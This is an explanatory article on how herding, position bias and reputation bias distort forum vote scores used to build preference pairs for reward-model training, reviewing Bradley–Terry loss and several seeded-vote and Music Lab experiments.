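# Herding and Social Influence Bias in Reward-Model Training Data Built from Forum Votes

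## Forum votes, preference pairs and reward models

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. Developers use it to train language models to produce responses for which that number is high. They train the reward model on preference pairs, each of which contains two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the preferred one. Developers often pay annotators for these labels or generate them with another language model, but some derive them from votes on public forums. Readers have voted on millions of answers on Reddit and on Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Voters on these sites can usually see earlier votes, which influence their own, so an answer's final score reflects accidents of its early voting history as well as readers' judgement of the text.

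For example, a forum user might ask how to remove rust from a cast-iron pan. One answer recommends steel wool and has a score of 40. Another recommends soaking the pan in vinegar and has a score of 12. In the training data, these become one record containing the question, the two answers and the label "the first is better". The scores may remain in the file as extra columns, but the reward model does not receive them. It also does not receive the authors' names, the posting times or the order in which the votes arrived.

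### How forums collect and rank votes

Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009), a blog post about ranking, defines the vote score of a post or comment as its upvotes minus its downvotes. The score doesn't show how many votes of each kind were cast, so a score of 40 can mean 40 upvotes and no downvotes, or 100 upvotes and 60 downvotes. Reddit scores start at 1 instead of 0, according to the documentation of Stanford's Human Preferences dataset.

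Voting rules also differ between sites. Stack Overflow users earn reputation points when others upvote their contributions, and lose some when they cast a downvote. Reddit has no such penalty, so downvotes are probably more common there. Stack Overflow has historically required 15 reputation points to upvote and 125 to downvote, but it relaxed these rules by giving newcomers "free votes" (Stack Overflow, 2025).

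Both sites use votes to decide what the next reader sees first. Stack Overflow sorts answers by score. Until September 2021, it also pinned the accepted answer, the one the asker had ticked, to the top regardless of its score. Sister sites such as Super User and Code Review chose to keep doing this.

Reddit's "best" order for comments instead treats the votes so far as a sample of how all readers would vote. It ranks each comment by a cautious estimate of its share of upvotes, set low enough that the true share exceeds it with, say, 95 percent probability. The cartoonist Randall Munroe, who explained the method for Reddit, gave the example of a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote, which can outrank one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes. The estimate is about 68 percent for the first comment and 56 percent for the second. But the second has the higher vote score, 20 against 9, leaving out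 the point Reddit gives each comment at the start. A dataset that labels by score would therefore label as preferred the comment that Reddit's own ranking puts lower.

In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) logged the activity of 309 registered Reddit users for a year and found that they re-sorted a list in only 3 percent of page loads. The default order therefore determines what most readers see first, and their votes in turn affect that order.

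### From a label to a reward

To turn labels into numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a judge preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The logistic function σ converts any difference into a probability. Equal rewards give one half, and a difference of 2 in A's favour gives 0.88. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on training from human feedback, derives the loss from this formula. Training should make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm of the probability and flipping its sign gives a quantity to minimise for each pair, where A is the response that the label prefers:

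$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Suppose that early in training the reward model gives the steel-wool answer 0.5 and the vinegar answer 1.0. The difference is −0.5, so the predicted probability that people prefer steel wool is 0.38, and the loss is about 0.97. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss. Some steps later the rewards might be 1.2 and 0.2, which raises the probability to 0.73 and cuts the loss to 0.31. The strength of the push to widen the gap equals one minus the probability, so it has fallen from 0.62 to 0.27. Pairs that contradict the model's current ranking therefore produce the strongest push, which is useful if the label is right but harmful if it is wrong.

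The loss depends on which answer scored higher, not on the scores themselves, so a pair scored 40 and 12 trains the model exactly as a pair scored 13 and 12 does. Each score is an answer's upvotes minus its downvotes, and the two answers had partly different voters. The scores of 40 and 12 therefore can't be read as 52 people choosing between the answers, with 40 of them, or 77 percent, choosing steel wool.

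After this training, developers use the reward model's scores in place of votes. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the average reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In rejection sampling, which is simpler, the language model writes several responses to each prompt, and developers keep the highest-scoring ones as further training data. Both methods favor responses with high scores, so if mistakes in the labels lead the reward model to score a trait too highly, the language model can learn to produce that trait.

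Developers still use the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert calls "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a Bradley–Terry reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model and treats its output as a proxy for quality. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) keep the same loss but learn a weight for each training pair, because preference data can contain spam, bot-written entries and inconsistent judgements.

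### Herding, position bias and reputation bias

Votes can be distorted in more systematic ways than by spam. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) distinguish three influences on a vote other than the content, and explain each by imagining the same content appearing twice.

Herding, or social influence bias, is the change in a person's vote caused by seeing how others have voted. For example, two copies of the vinegar answer might appear in equally prominent places, one showing a score of 6 and the other 0. A reader who would have upvoted neither without seeing the scores shows herding if they upvote the copy with 6 because they assume six people can't all be wrong.

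Position bias is the extra votes an item gets because the page displays it higher. If a page hid all scores and showed one copy of a post at the top and another in tenth place, more people would read the top copy and so more would upvote it, even if every reader judged carefully and alone. In the logs that Glenski and colleagues collected, users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth. Some of that gap presumably arose because better posts rise to the top, so it overstates the effect of position alone.

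Reputation bias is the extra votes an item gets because of its author's visible standing. If a user with several gold badges and a newcomer post identical text, the user with the badges may get more upvotes.

These influences act together on a real page. Stack Exchange shows each answer's score beside it and the author's reputation and badges below it, and sorts answers by score by default. An early upvote can therefore raise both an answer's visible score and its position on the page. Dev and colleagues point out that this makes herding and position bias hard to tell apart in ordinary voting records. Answers posted earlier also have more time to gather votes, whatever their rank.

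These biases do not always make a label wrong. If the better answer got the early votes, herding only widens its lead. The label is wrong when a bias reverses the order of the two answers. At 13 votes to 12, two extra upvotes for the second answer are enough. At 40 to 12 it takes 29, but herding makes a shift that large more likely than it would be if votes were independent, because each upvote raises the score that the next voter sees.

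### What a vote label takes for granted

If one answer scores 40 and another scores 12, a developer who concludes that people prefer the first has to assume that voters compared the two answers, voted independently of one another, judged the text itself, and resemble the people the model will serve.

Paid annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one, sometimes on a graded scale, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Forum voters work down a list and vote on one answer at a time. A voter can upvote both pan answers, or upvote the steel wool answer and leave the page before reaching the vinegar one. A low score can mean that readers found an answer weak or that few of them saw it, and the label is the same in either case. Even a direct comparison shows only that one answer was preferred to the other, and both could be bad advice.

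A crowd's total is worth more than one person's opinion when people judge independently, because their errors tend to cancel. Dev and colleagues note that the "wisdom of crowds" depends on this condition and that visible scores undermine it. More votes don't necessarily help, because a thousand voters who simply follow the first ten add almost no information. Stanford's documentation acknowledges this problem with its own labels, citing a 2013 experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on the influence of visible scores.

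There is direct evidence that many voters do not read the posts they vote on. In the study by Glenski and colleagues, participants voted on 41,540 posts, and for 73 percent of these they had opened neither the content nor the comments before voting. The figure for answers is probably much lower, because a Reddit post usually appears in a list as a headline, with the content a click away, whereas the text of a comment is already in front of the voter. But a voter who reads an answer may still vote for it because of something other than its merits, such as the author's gold badge. The reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so a vote cast for the badge enters training as a vote for the author's words. If users with badges tend to write long answers, the model can learn to overvalue length.

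Stanford's documentation describes Reddit's users as disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. Those who vote are a narrower group still, since about half of the participants whom Glenski and colleagues followed voted in fewer than 1 percent of their interactions with the site. Stack Overflow's reputation thresholds long kept newcomers from voting, though newcomers may be the people most like language-model users with beginner's questions. Paid annotators raise a similar problem. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the same course, lists as an open question whether labels that people produce at work carry over to end users. Forum votes look weaker than paid labels on comparison and independence, because a labelling project can show each annotator both answers at once and keep the annotators apart.

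### Why developers use votes anyway

Good preference labels are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000 and warns that buyers should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prices each human comparison at $2 to $5. At that rate, the roughly 15 million pairs that *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drew from Stack Exchange would have cost $30 million to $75 million. By comparison, the main human dataset in the experiments by Driss and colleagues, which comes from a site where users compare chatbots' answers, has 155,577 pairs.

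In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) wanted a small language model that could help volunteers write replies on r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. Expert labels for such material are costly, sensitive and hard to collect in quantity, so they gathered more than 310,000 pairings of posts with comments and used the votes to build preference pairs. They trained the language model directly on these preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but the labels rest on the same assumptions about voters. Those assumptions matter more here than for questions about rusty pans, because the reply that passing readers upvote may not be the one that helps the person who posted.

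Cost is a weaker reason to use forum votes than it used to be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the price of labels from a language model at a tenth of the human price and their agreement with human judges at 85 to 90 percent, and Driss and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash relabel their whole human dataset. Forums still provide questions from people who wanted an answer and replies from people who may have faced the same problem, which cheap labels do not. A drawback for training is that the replies, at least the older ones, were written by people. Lambert reports that preference data works best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models differ in how they write.

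## Experiments that add a random vote to a post or comment

An answer with three upvotes after ten minutes will probably finish with a higher score than an answer with none. Readers may have followed the early votes, or the answer may be better. Ordinary voting records can't distinguish between these explanations, because good answers tend to attract upvotes both early and late.

To see the problem, let D be 1 for an item that got an early upvote and 0 for an item that did not. Let S be the item's final score, leaving out that upvote, and let S₀ be the score it would have reached without it. Then

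$$E[S \mid D=1] - E[S \mid D=0] = \underbrace{E[S - S_0 \mid D=1]}_{\text{influence}} + \underbrace{E[S_0 \mid D=1] - E[S_0 \mid D=0]}_{\text{difference in the items themselves}}$$

Voting records give the left side of the equation but not how it divides between the two terms on the right, because nobody observes S₀ for an item that did get the upvote. Comparing items of similar length or with similar authors accounts only for differences that researchers can measure. If researchers instead assign the upvote at random, good and bad answers are equally likely to receive it, so the last term is zero apart from chance.

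Several teams have added a single upvote or downvote, called a seeded vote, to randomly chosen posts or comments on live sites and compared their final scores with those of items they left alone.

### The 2013 experiment on a news site

The best-known of these experiments is by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*. It ran for five months on a news-aggregation site that the researchers could not name for legal reasons, though Aral compares it to Reddit in MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Of the 101,281 comments in the experiment, 4,049 received a seeded upvote at the moment of posting, 1,942 received a seeded downvote, and the other 95,290 served as a control group. Other users could not tell a seeded vote from a real one. The site listed comments by time instead of score, so a seeded vote changed the score readers saw but not the comment's place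 on the page.

A seeded upvote made readers 32 percent more likely to upvote the comment. If 50 of every 1,000 readers would normally upvote it, 66 would do so after the seeded upvote. The effect accumulated as more people voted, and final scores were 25 percent higher on average.

According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, a review of research on online behaviour, comments with a seeded downvote attracted more downvotes than the control group, but the increase in upvotes was larger. Their final scores were slightly higher than the control group's, a difference that chance could explain. Taylor writes in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a blog post about the experiment, that some readers followed the downvote, others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out. Seeded downvotes can therefore have a good deal of influence on individual votes even when their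 average effect is near zero.

The 25 percent figure is also an average over topics with different results. Muchnik and colleagues detected herding on upvotes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or entertainment. Some of these null results may only reflect small samples, since the roughly 4,000 seeded upvotes were spread over all the topics. Users of the site could mark one another as friends or enemies, and herding also depended on whether a friend or an enemy had written the comment.

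### Changed opinions and extra voters

A seeded upvote can raise a comment's score without changing anyone's opinion of it. Suppose that without the seeded vote, 50 people would vote on a comment, 40 up and 10 down, for a score of 30. If a visible upvote draws attention to the comment and 10 percent more people vote, in the same proportions, there are 44 upvotes and 11 downvotes and the score is 33. If the same 50 people vote but two switch from down to up, the score is 34. The two scores are nearly the same, but in the first case every voter judged the comment as they would have without the seeded upvote.

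A seeded upvote might also attract extra voters, mainly people who upvote most of what they read. The share of upvotes would then rise even though nobody had changed their mind.

Muchnik and colleagues observed the same users many times, including when a user saw a comment and didn't vote. This let them compare the people who voted on seeded comments with those who voted on other comments, and check how the same groups of people voted with and without a seeded vote. Taylor reports that they found little evidence that seeded votes attracted a different type of voter. The share of upvotes did change within groups of users, and the researchers concluded that changed opinion was at least a significant part of the effect. Turnout also rose after both seeded upvotes and seeded downvotes.

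The rise in turnout helps explain the result for downvotes. Users of the site mostly voted up, so extra voters tended to raise a score even when a downvote had attracted them. In the example above, suppose a seeded downvote draws 55 voters instead of 50 and lowers the share of upvotes from 80 to 78 percent. The comment then gets 43 upvotes and 12 downvotes, for a score of 31, close to the 30 it would have had without the seeded vote.

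"Changed opinion" here means a changed vote. A reader who upvotes because others did may have come to think better of the comment, or may only be going along with them. Neither the experiment nor the score shows which of these happened.

### Seeded votes on Reddit posts

*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) reports an experiment run on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and randomly assigned it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. It cast any vote after a random delay of 0, 0.5, 1, 5, 10, 30 or 60 minutes. Four days later it recorded the post's score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. The sample contained 93,019 posts, of which the program upvoted 30,998 and downvoted 30,796.

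Seeded upvotes raised the mean final score by 11.02 percent, and seeded downvotes lowered it by 5.15 percent. Posts with a seeded upvote were also 7.9 percent more likely than control posts to reach a score of 1,000 and 24.6 percent more likely to reach 2,000. Both are relative increases in a small probability, and the researchers give no margin of error for either. The 24.6 percent figure in particular is based on the few posts that reach 2,000.

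The median final score for posts was 2 in the control group. A seeded upvote left it at 2, and a seeded downvote lowered it to 1. Glenski and colleagues estimate that only about 0.25 percent of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view.

The mean can rise while the median stays the same because a few posts collect most of the votes. Suppose there are 100 posts, 99 with a score of 2 and one with a score of 2,000. Their mean is about 22. If one more post reaches 2,000, the mean nearly doubles to about 42, although the other 98 scores haven't changed. An average increase of 11 percent therefore probably reflects a slightly higher chance that a post with a seeded upvote gets a very high score, rather than an 11 percent gain for every post.

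This skew also makes the averages hard to test. The posts' scores had a skewness of 11.2, compared with zero for a symmetric distribution. Glenski and colleagues therefore removed the top 1 percent of posts, which cut the skewness to 6.5 and made the effects of both seeded upvotes and seeded downvotes statistically significant. But a seeded upvote may have put some of the removed posts in the top 1 percent, in which case removing them discards part of the effect. They also compared the logarithms of the scores, which required dropping every post with a score of zero or below, including any that a seeded downvote had pushed there.

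A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test avoids both problems because it uses every post and no averages. It compares the share of posts at or below each possible score in two groups and reports the largest gap. The gap from the control group was 8 percentage points for posts with a seeded upvote and 11 points for posts with a seeded downvote, both far larger than chance would produce in samples of this size. By this measure, downvotes had a larger effect than upvotes, although their effect on the mean was only half as large. This is probably because a seeded downvote took about a point from many ordinary posts but did not reduce a post's chance of becoming very popular, whereas a seeded upvote made the biggest difference among posts that were already doing well.

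The researchers expected an immediate vote to matter more than a late one, but the delay made little difference to the mean. For upvotes, the largest gap between the distributions shrank only from 8.7 points with no delay to 7.8 points after an hour. Perhaps most posts still have so few votes after an hour that one more stands out.

The effects also varied between Reddit's topic forums, called subreddits. Among the 500 with the most posts, 22 percent showed a significant effect of seeded upvotes, 21.6 percent showed one for seeded downvotes, and 5.4 percent showed both. About 4.8 percent would show both if the two effects were unrelated, so there is little sign that some communities are more prone to herding in general.

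### Seeded votes on Reddit comments

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) also reports a second experiment, on comments, which ran over the same months as the one on posts. It is closer to the training data because preference pairs usually come from answers and comments. The program took the top post in Reddit's "rising" list, found the newest comment on it, and applied the same random votes and delays.

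Comments responded very differently from posts. A seeded downvote reduced their mean final score by 37.4 percent and their chance of reaching a score of 2,000 by 46.6 percent. A seeded upvote did not significantly increase the mean. Timing also mattered more for comments, and an upvote cast an hour after the comment appeared had no clear effect.

Comment scores were even more skewed than post scores, and most comments never received a vote, so their means also need to be interpreted with care. When Glenski and Weninger used a Mann–Whitney test to compare the ranks of the scores instead of their averages, seeded upvotes made a clearly detectable difference, and the evidence was stronger for upvotes than for downvotes. Upvotes seem to have changed many scores slightly without moving the average much, so the small change in the average does not mean that upvotes have no influence on Reddit comments.

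There is a more serious reason to doubt the 37.4 percent. The program was supposed to assign comments to the three groups with equal probability, which should have put about 32,160 in each. The groups actually contained 35,704 comments with a seeded upvote, 31,830 with a seeded downvote and 28,952 controls. Chance can't explain differences this large, although the post experiment, with the same design, produced nearly equal groups. Either the assignment went wrong or the researchers lost comments from some groups more than others, and Glenski and Weninger don't say which. If the lost control comments were mostly low-scoring ones, for instance, the control average would be too high and the effect of downvotes exaggerated. (The paper's introduction gives the sample as 128,316 comments, not 96,486. The difference is exactly 31,830, so it probably counts the comments with seeded downvotes twice.)

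### Why the experiments disagree about downvotes

| Experiment | Items | Default order | Mean score after a seeded upvote | Mean score after a seeded downvote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues | 101,281 comments on a news site | By time | +25% | No significant change |
| Glenski and colleagues | 93,019 Reddit posts | By votes | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Glenski and Weninger | 96,486 Reddit comments | By votes, within each thread | No significant change | −37.4% |

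The percentages are not directly comparable, because typical scores differ between sites and between posts and comments. More importantly, a seeded vote on the news site changed only the displayed score, so the experiment isolated herding. On Reddit it also moved the item up or down the page, so the results combine herding with position bias. Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the gain for posts to greater visibility. This is plausible because most votes on Reddit are upvotes, so more readers should mean a higher score. But they didn't record where each item appeared on the page, so they couldn't measure how much visibility contributed.

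Visibility could also explain why readers corrected downvotes on the news site but not on Reddit, since readers can correct an unfair downvote only if they see the comment. A seeded downvote did not move a comment on the news site, but on Reddit it lowered the comment's position, so people who might have upvoted it were less likely to see it. Glenski and Weninger point out that Reddit showed only the top 200 comments on a post by default, so a single downvote could be enough to hide a comment in a long thread.

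Reddit's "best" order ranks comments by a cautious estimate of their share of upvotes, and it is very sensitive to the first vote. If the ranking counts the upvote that each comment starts with, the estimate for a new comment is about 27 percent. Another upvote raises it to about 42 percent, while a downvote lowers it to about 12 percent. An upvote added by an experiment moves a new comment above all those that nobody has voted on, but usually not above established comments with dozens of upvotes. An added downvote moves it below all those that nobody has voted on, and in a busy thread, people may never see it again.

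The news-site experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. It had 1,942 comments with seeded downvotes, compared with more than 30,000 items in each of the Reddit experiments. With scores this uneven, a true fall of 5 percent could easily go unnoticed in the smaller sample, though a fall of 37 percent would be much harder to miss. The results for Reddit posts and for the news site may therefore not conflict.

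Users of the news site also had friends there, who may have been quicker to correct a downvote, whereas Reddit users are mostly strangers to one another. When Glenski and colleagues looked for pairs of users who regularly talked to each other, they found that more than 99.9 percent of comments were replies to someone the commenter had never replied to before.

A recent experiment on Facebook offers indirect support for the idea that negative signals attract participants. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, randomly varied the comments beneath a racial justice organisation's posts, which reached about a million US users. Opposing comments increased reactions, comments and link clicks by 15 to 43 percent compared with no comments, while supportive comments had little effect. In a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments made attitudes less progressive and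 reduced donations to the organisation, so the extra activity did not mean that readers rejected the criticism. Comments contain arguments, though, and give readers much more to respond to than a bare downvote does.

### Newer experiments, including null results

The largest recent experiment with seeded votes found no herding. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) gave one or two upvotes to randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow between June and October 2022. Their final sample had 22,856 questions. They mainly tested whether an upvote encourages the person who asked. Within four weeks, users whose questions were upvoted in the experiment were 6.3 percent more likely to ask another question and 12.9 percent more likely to answer someone else's.

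The researchers also checked whether the seeded upvotes attracted others. Excluding the seeded votes, the scores of upvoted questions rose by 0.009 points less than those of the control group, a difference well within chance. This is limited evidence against herding because questions received few votes, and the average control question gained only 0.07 points in four weeks. The standard error of 0.013 gives a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.034 to 0.016, and an increase of 0.016 would be nearly a quarter of the control group's average gain. The experiment therefore barely rules out a proportional effect as large as the one on the news site.

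The paper also reports that after four weeks, upvoted questions had on average 0.218 more votes than control questions, which is hard to reconcile with its null result on herding. If this difference includes the seeded upvotes, it should be at least 1, and if it excludes them, it should be close to zero. Wachs and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so the null result needs replication before it counts as strong evidence.

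The evidence on visibility is clearer. Upvoted questions had about 12 more views than the control group's 75. Among questions with no answer at the start, a seeded upvote raised the chance of getting one by 7.9 percentage points. On this site, the extra attention seems to have led to answers more than to votes. However, about a third of the original sample dropped out, mostly because users deleted their questions, and this happened more often in the control group.

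In *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, Jiang (2025) upvoted answers instead of questions on Stack Overflow. This would have been a better test of the votes behind preference pairs, but Jiang measured what the users who posted the answers did next, not how other people voted on those answers. The experiment ran from August 2023 to January 2024 and included 12,182 users, about half of whom received one upvote on an answer they had posted three days earlier. Users who received an upvote were about 16 percent more likely to post another answer within three weeks. The share who cast at least one upvote also rose by 2.7 percentage points from 37 percent, and the share who cast at least one downvote rose by 1.1 points from 5.5 percent. An early vote can therefore affect scores elsewhere on the site by changing who posts and votes.

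Jiang argues that one upvote hardly moves a question on Stack Overflow's front page, which lists questions by recent activity. One upvote could still move an answer on its question's page, where answers appear in order of score. An experiment that randomly upvoted answers and recorded their later votes and positions would provide the most direct evidence about the scores that datasets use, but none of the experiments described here did this.

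Other signals of approval have produced mixed results. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, had apparent humans and bots give symbolic awards to Reddit users. The awards did not increase the recipients' activity or the impact of what they posted later, and awards that bots described as lottery prizes could reduce both. *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* repeats an earlier experiment on internet petitions that found no significant effect of early signatures. In the repeat, petitions that started with more signatures attracted more, but the effect was small.

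### Whether later votes undo early ones

Even if early votes influence the readers who come next, later readers might gradually correct the result. Some theoretical work predicts this for sites that show an average rating, such as a number of stars. Suppose each reader's rating is a mixture of their own opinion x and the displayed average a, with weight w on the average:

$$\text{rating} = (1-w)\,x + w\,a$$

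Suppose readers' own opinions average 3 stars, the site shows 5, and readers give the displayed rating a weight w of one half. New ratings will then average 4, which lowers the displayed average and so lowers later ratings, and the average keeps falling towards 3. As long as w is the same for everyone and less than 1, early influence eventually fades.

Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, show that this can fail if w depends on both the reader's opinion and the displayed average. For example, suppose half the readers would give 1 star and half would give 5, but anyone more than two stars away from the displayed average repeats it. If the early average is 4.5, half the readers give 5 stars and the other half give 4.5, so the average climbs towards 5. If the early average is 1.5, it sinks towards 1. The same readers can therefore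 give the same product opposite ratings, and adding more readers makes the result more extreme. This is a theoretical possibility, and the example doesn't show how often real readers behave this way.

An early bias is harder to correct in a vote score than in an average rating, because a vote score is a total. Suppose an early upvote prompts two more people to upvote, and everyone after them judges independently. The effect on an average rating shrinks as more ratings arrive, but the two extra upvotes stay in a vote score unless later readers deliberately vote the other way. Readers of the news site offset seeded downvotes in this way, but not seeded upvotes.

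## How ranking and author reputation add to the effect of early votes

On a site that sorts by score, an early upvote can change the next reader's opinion of an answer and also moves the answer up the page. More people then read the answer, some of them upvote it, and the higher score keeps it near the top. This loop can occur even if voters ignore the displayed scores.

Imagine that the two answers about the rusty pan are equally good, and that one in ten people who read either answer upvotes it. Every visitor reads the top answer, but only half go on to the one below. A thousand visitors will then give the top answer about 100 upvotes and the other about 50. Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, write the chance that a visitor votes for an item as a product:

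$$P(\text{vote}) = v \times a$$

Here v is the item's visibility, the chance that a visitor looks at its position, and a is its appeal, the chance that a visitor who looks at the item votes for it. In the example, both answers have an appeal of 0.1, and their visibilities are 1 and 0.5.

The answer that gets the first upvote takes the top position, and while it stays there, each new upvote has a two-in-three chance of going to it. If ties leave the order unchanged, that answer will finish ahead about 80 percent of the time, even though the two answers are equally good. If every visitor read both answers, the first upvote would matter less as more votes came in. Herding strengthens this feedback loop by making the top answer more appealing as well as more visible.

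Sometimes the loop never starts because readers ignore a post when it first appears. *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored* (Olson, 2015) describes a 2013 study by Eric Gilbert of r/pics, a subreddit for pictures. Reddit users had ignored about 52 percent of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. The same links became popular on a second or third attempt, so the pictures can't explain the early failures, though the titles and posting times may have differed. Gilbert looked only at links that eventually succeeded, so the figure doesn't show what share of all ignored links deserved better. People repost answers far less often than pictures, so a good answer that readers miss the first time will probably keep its low score, and a dataset may label it as the worse of a pair.

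### Parallel histories in the Music Lab experiments

A forum thread runs only once, so we can't see how its votes would have gone if the early ones had been different. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running several copies of the same music market at once. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose songs to listen to, rated them and could then download them.

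One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", in which participants also saw how many earlier members of their world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, arranged randomly for each participant, so a song's count did not affect its position. In the second, the songs in the eight worlds appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

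The researchers measured how unequal the downloads were within each world and how much a song's share of downloads differed between worlds. For the second measure, if m is a song's share of all downloads in a world, its unpredictability is the average gap over every pair of worlds j and k:

$$u = \text{average of } |m_j - m_k|$$

If a song gets 5 percent of the downloads in one world and 1 percent in another, the gap for that pair of worlds is 4 percentage points. Some gap would arise by chance without social influence, so the researchers also split the group that saw no download counts into random halves and measured the gap between them.

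In both experiments, downloads were spread more unequally across songs in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, and songs' shares of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, where the page ranked songs by downloads.

Unpredictability harms preference pairs more than inequality does, because the same two songs can get opposite labels in different worlds. Inequality by itself does no harm, since a wider lead leaves the label unchanged. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. A label is therefore least reliable when the two items are similar in quality.

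Salganik and colleagues treat the ranked column as a stronger form of social influence than the shuffled grid, but ranking also changes which songs people notice. Hogg and Lerman report that, in their earlier work, order alone could explain much of the inequality and unpredictability usually attributed to social influence. The first experiment is therefore better evidence of herding because song positions in the grid were random, though the counts may have affected which songs people tried more than how much they liked them.

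In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed participants a false popularity ranking of songs. Their experiment, with 12,207 participants, inverted the true ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs overall than they did with the true ranking.

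*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, an article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, describes how such a recovery can happen. Many people follow the majority, but some choose what they think is best. Their choices give others a reason to do the same, so the better option gains support until it takes the lead. This requires enough independent-minded people to notice the option, which is harder when it is at the bottom of a long page.

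### When a better answer can overtake a worse one

*Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much better an answer must be to recover from a bad start. The researchers asked about 1,800 online workers questions with correct numerical answers, such as how many dots a picture contained. One group typed in their own guesses. The other two chose the better of two randomly generated answers, shown one above the other. The researchers told one of these two groups nothing about the order. They told the other that the top answer was the most popular, although they had chosen it at random.

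Participants chose the top answer 59 percent of the time with the popularity label and 52 percent without it.

The researchers explain these choices with a simple model. A participant guesses at random with probability g. Otherwise, they take the top answer regardless of its quality with probability t, or else choose whichever answer is closer to their own private estimate. If s is the chance that the top answer is closer, then

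$$P(\text{choose top}) = \frac{g}{2} + (1-g)\,[\,t + (1-t)\,s\,]$$

The popularity label made people rely more on the ranking (t rose from 0.05 to 0.21) and guess less (g fell from 0.28 to 0.08).

Now suppose a site ranks the two answers by votes and the worse one is on top. The better answer can catch up only if it attracts more than half of the new votes from second place. With s now standing for the share of people who would pick the better answer on its merits, this requires

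$$s > \frac{1}{2(1-t)}$$

At t = 0.2, close to the value with the popularity label, the threshold is 62.5 percent. If 60 percent of people would pick the better answer on its merits, and g is 0.09 as in the simulations, the better answer receives about 66 percent of new votes when it is ranked first but only 48 percent when it is ranked second. The first few votes can therefore determine which answer wins, and more votes do not correct a bad start. In the simulations, worse answers could still be ranked first after 20,000 votes.

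Above the threshold, the better answer eventually wins, but this may take more votes than many answers ever get. If 70 percent of voters would pick it on its merits, it gets about 55 percent of new votes while ranked second and gains roughly 11 votes on its rival for every 100 cast. Making up a deficit of 10 would take about 90 votes, and making up a deficit of 200 would take about 1,800.

These numbers come from a task in which people had to pick exactly one answer, which forum voters don't have to do. The top answer also always had the popular label, so the results don't cover cases where a lower answer has the higher score. Burghardt and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar chance of choosing an answer in Stack Exchange data, which makes their result more relevant to forums. Their threshold also fits the Music Lab results, where the order of the best and worst songs was fairly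 stable but the order of those in between was not.

### Separating displayed scores from position

Hogg and Lerman tried to measure both influences in one experiment. They paid online workers to look through a list of 100 science stories and recommend those they thought reported important topics. Each story had a title, a summary and a link to the full text. Some participants saw the stories in a random order without vote counts. The researchers used these participants' votes to estimate how appealing each story was and how visible each position in the list was. A story at the top of the list got about five times as much attention as one in the middle.

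Other participants saw how many people had already recommended each story. Hogg and Lerman compared the votes each story received with the number expected from its appeal and position. Relative to that expected number, stories with the highest displayed counts received about twice as many votes as stories with the lowest. Visibility was about four times as high in the best quarter of positions as in the worst, and appeal was about three times as high in the best quarter of stories as in the worst. They conclude that displayed counts affect popularity about half as much as position or content does.

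This may overstate the influence of counts on a typical vote, because high counts were rare. The researchers divided the range of counts into four bands, and the top band contained only 165 of the roughly 81,300 times a participant saw a story with a count. More than nine in ten fell into the lowest band, so for most votes the counts on the page differed little.

The experiment also shows that counts changed people's judgements, not just what they noticed. Among participants who opened the full story, 66 percent of those who saw counts recommended it, compared with 50 percent of those who didn't. The increase also appeared when the researchers compared votes on the same story, which matters because people who saw counts opened fewer stories and might have been picking better ones. People who saw counts also spent about 20 percent less time on the task, which suggests that they used other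 people's votes to save effort.

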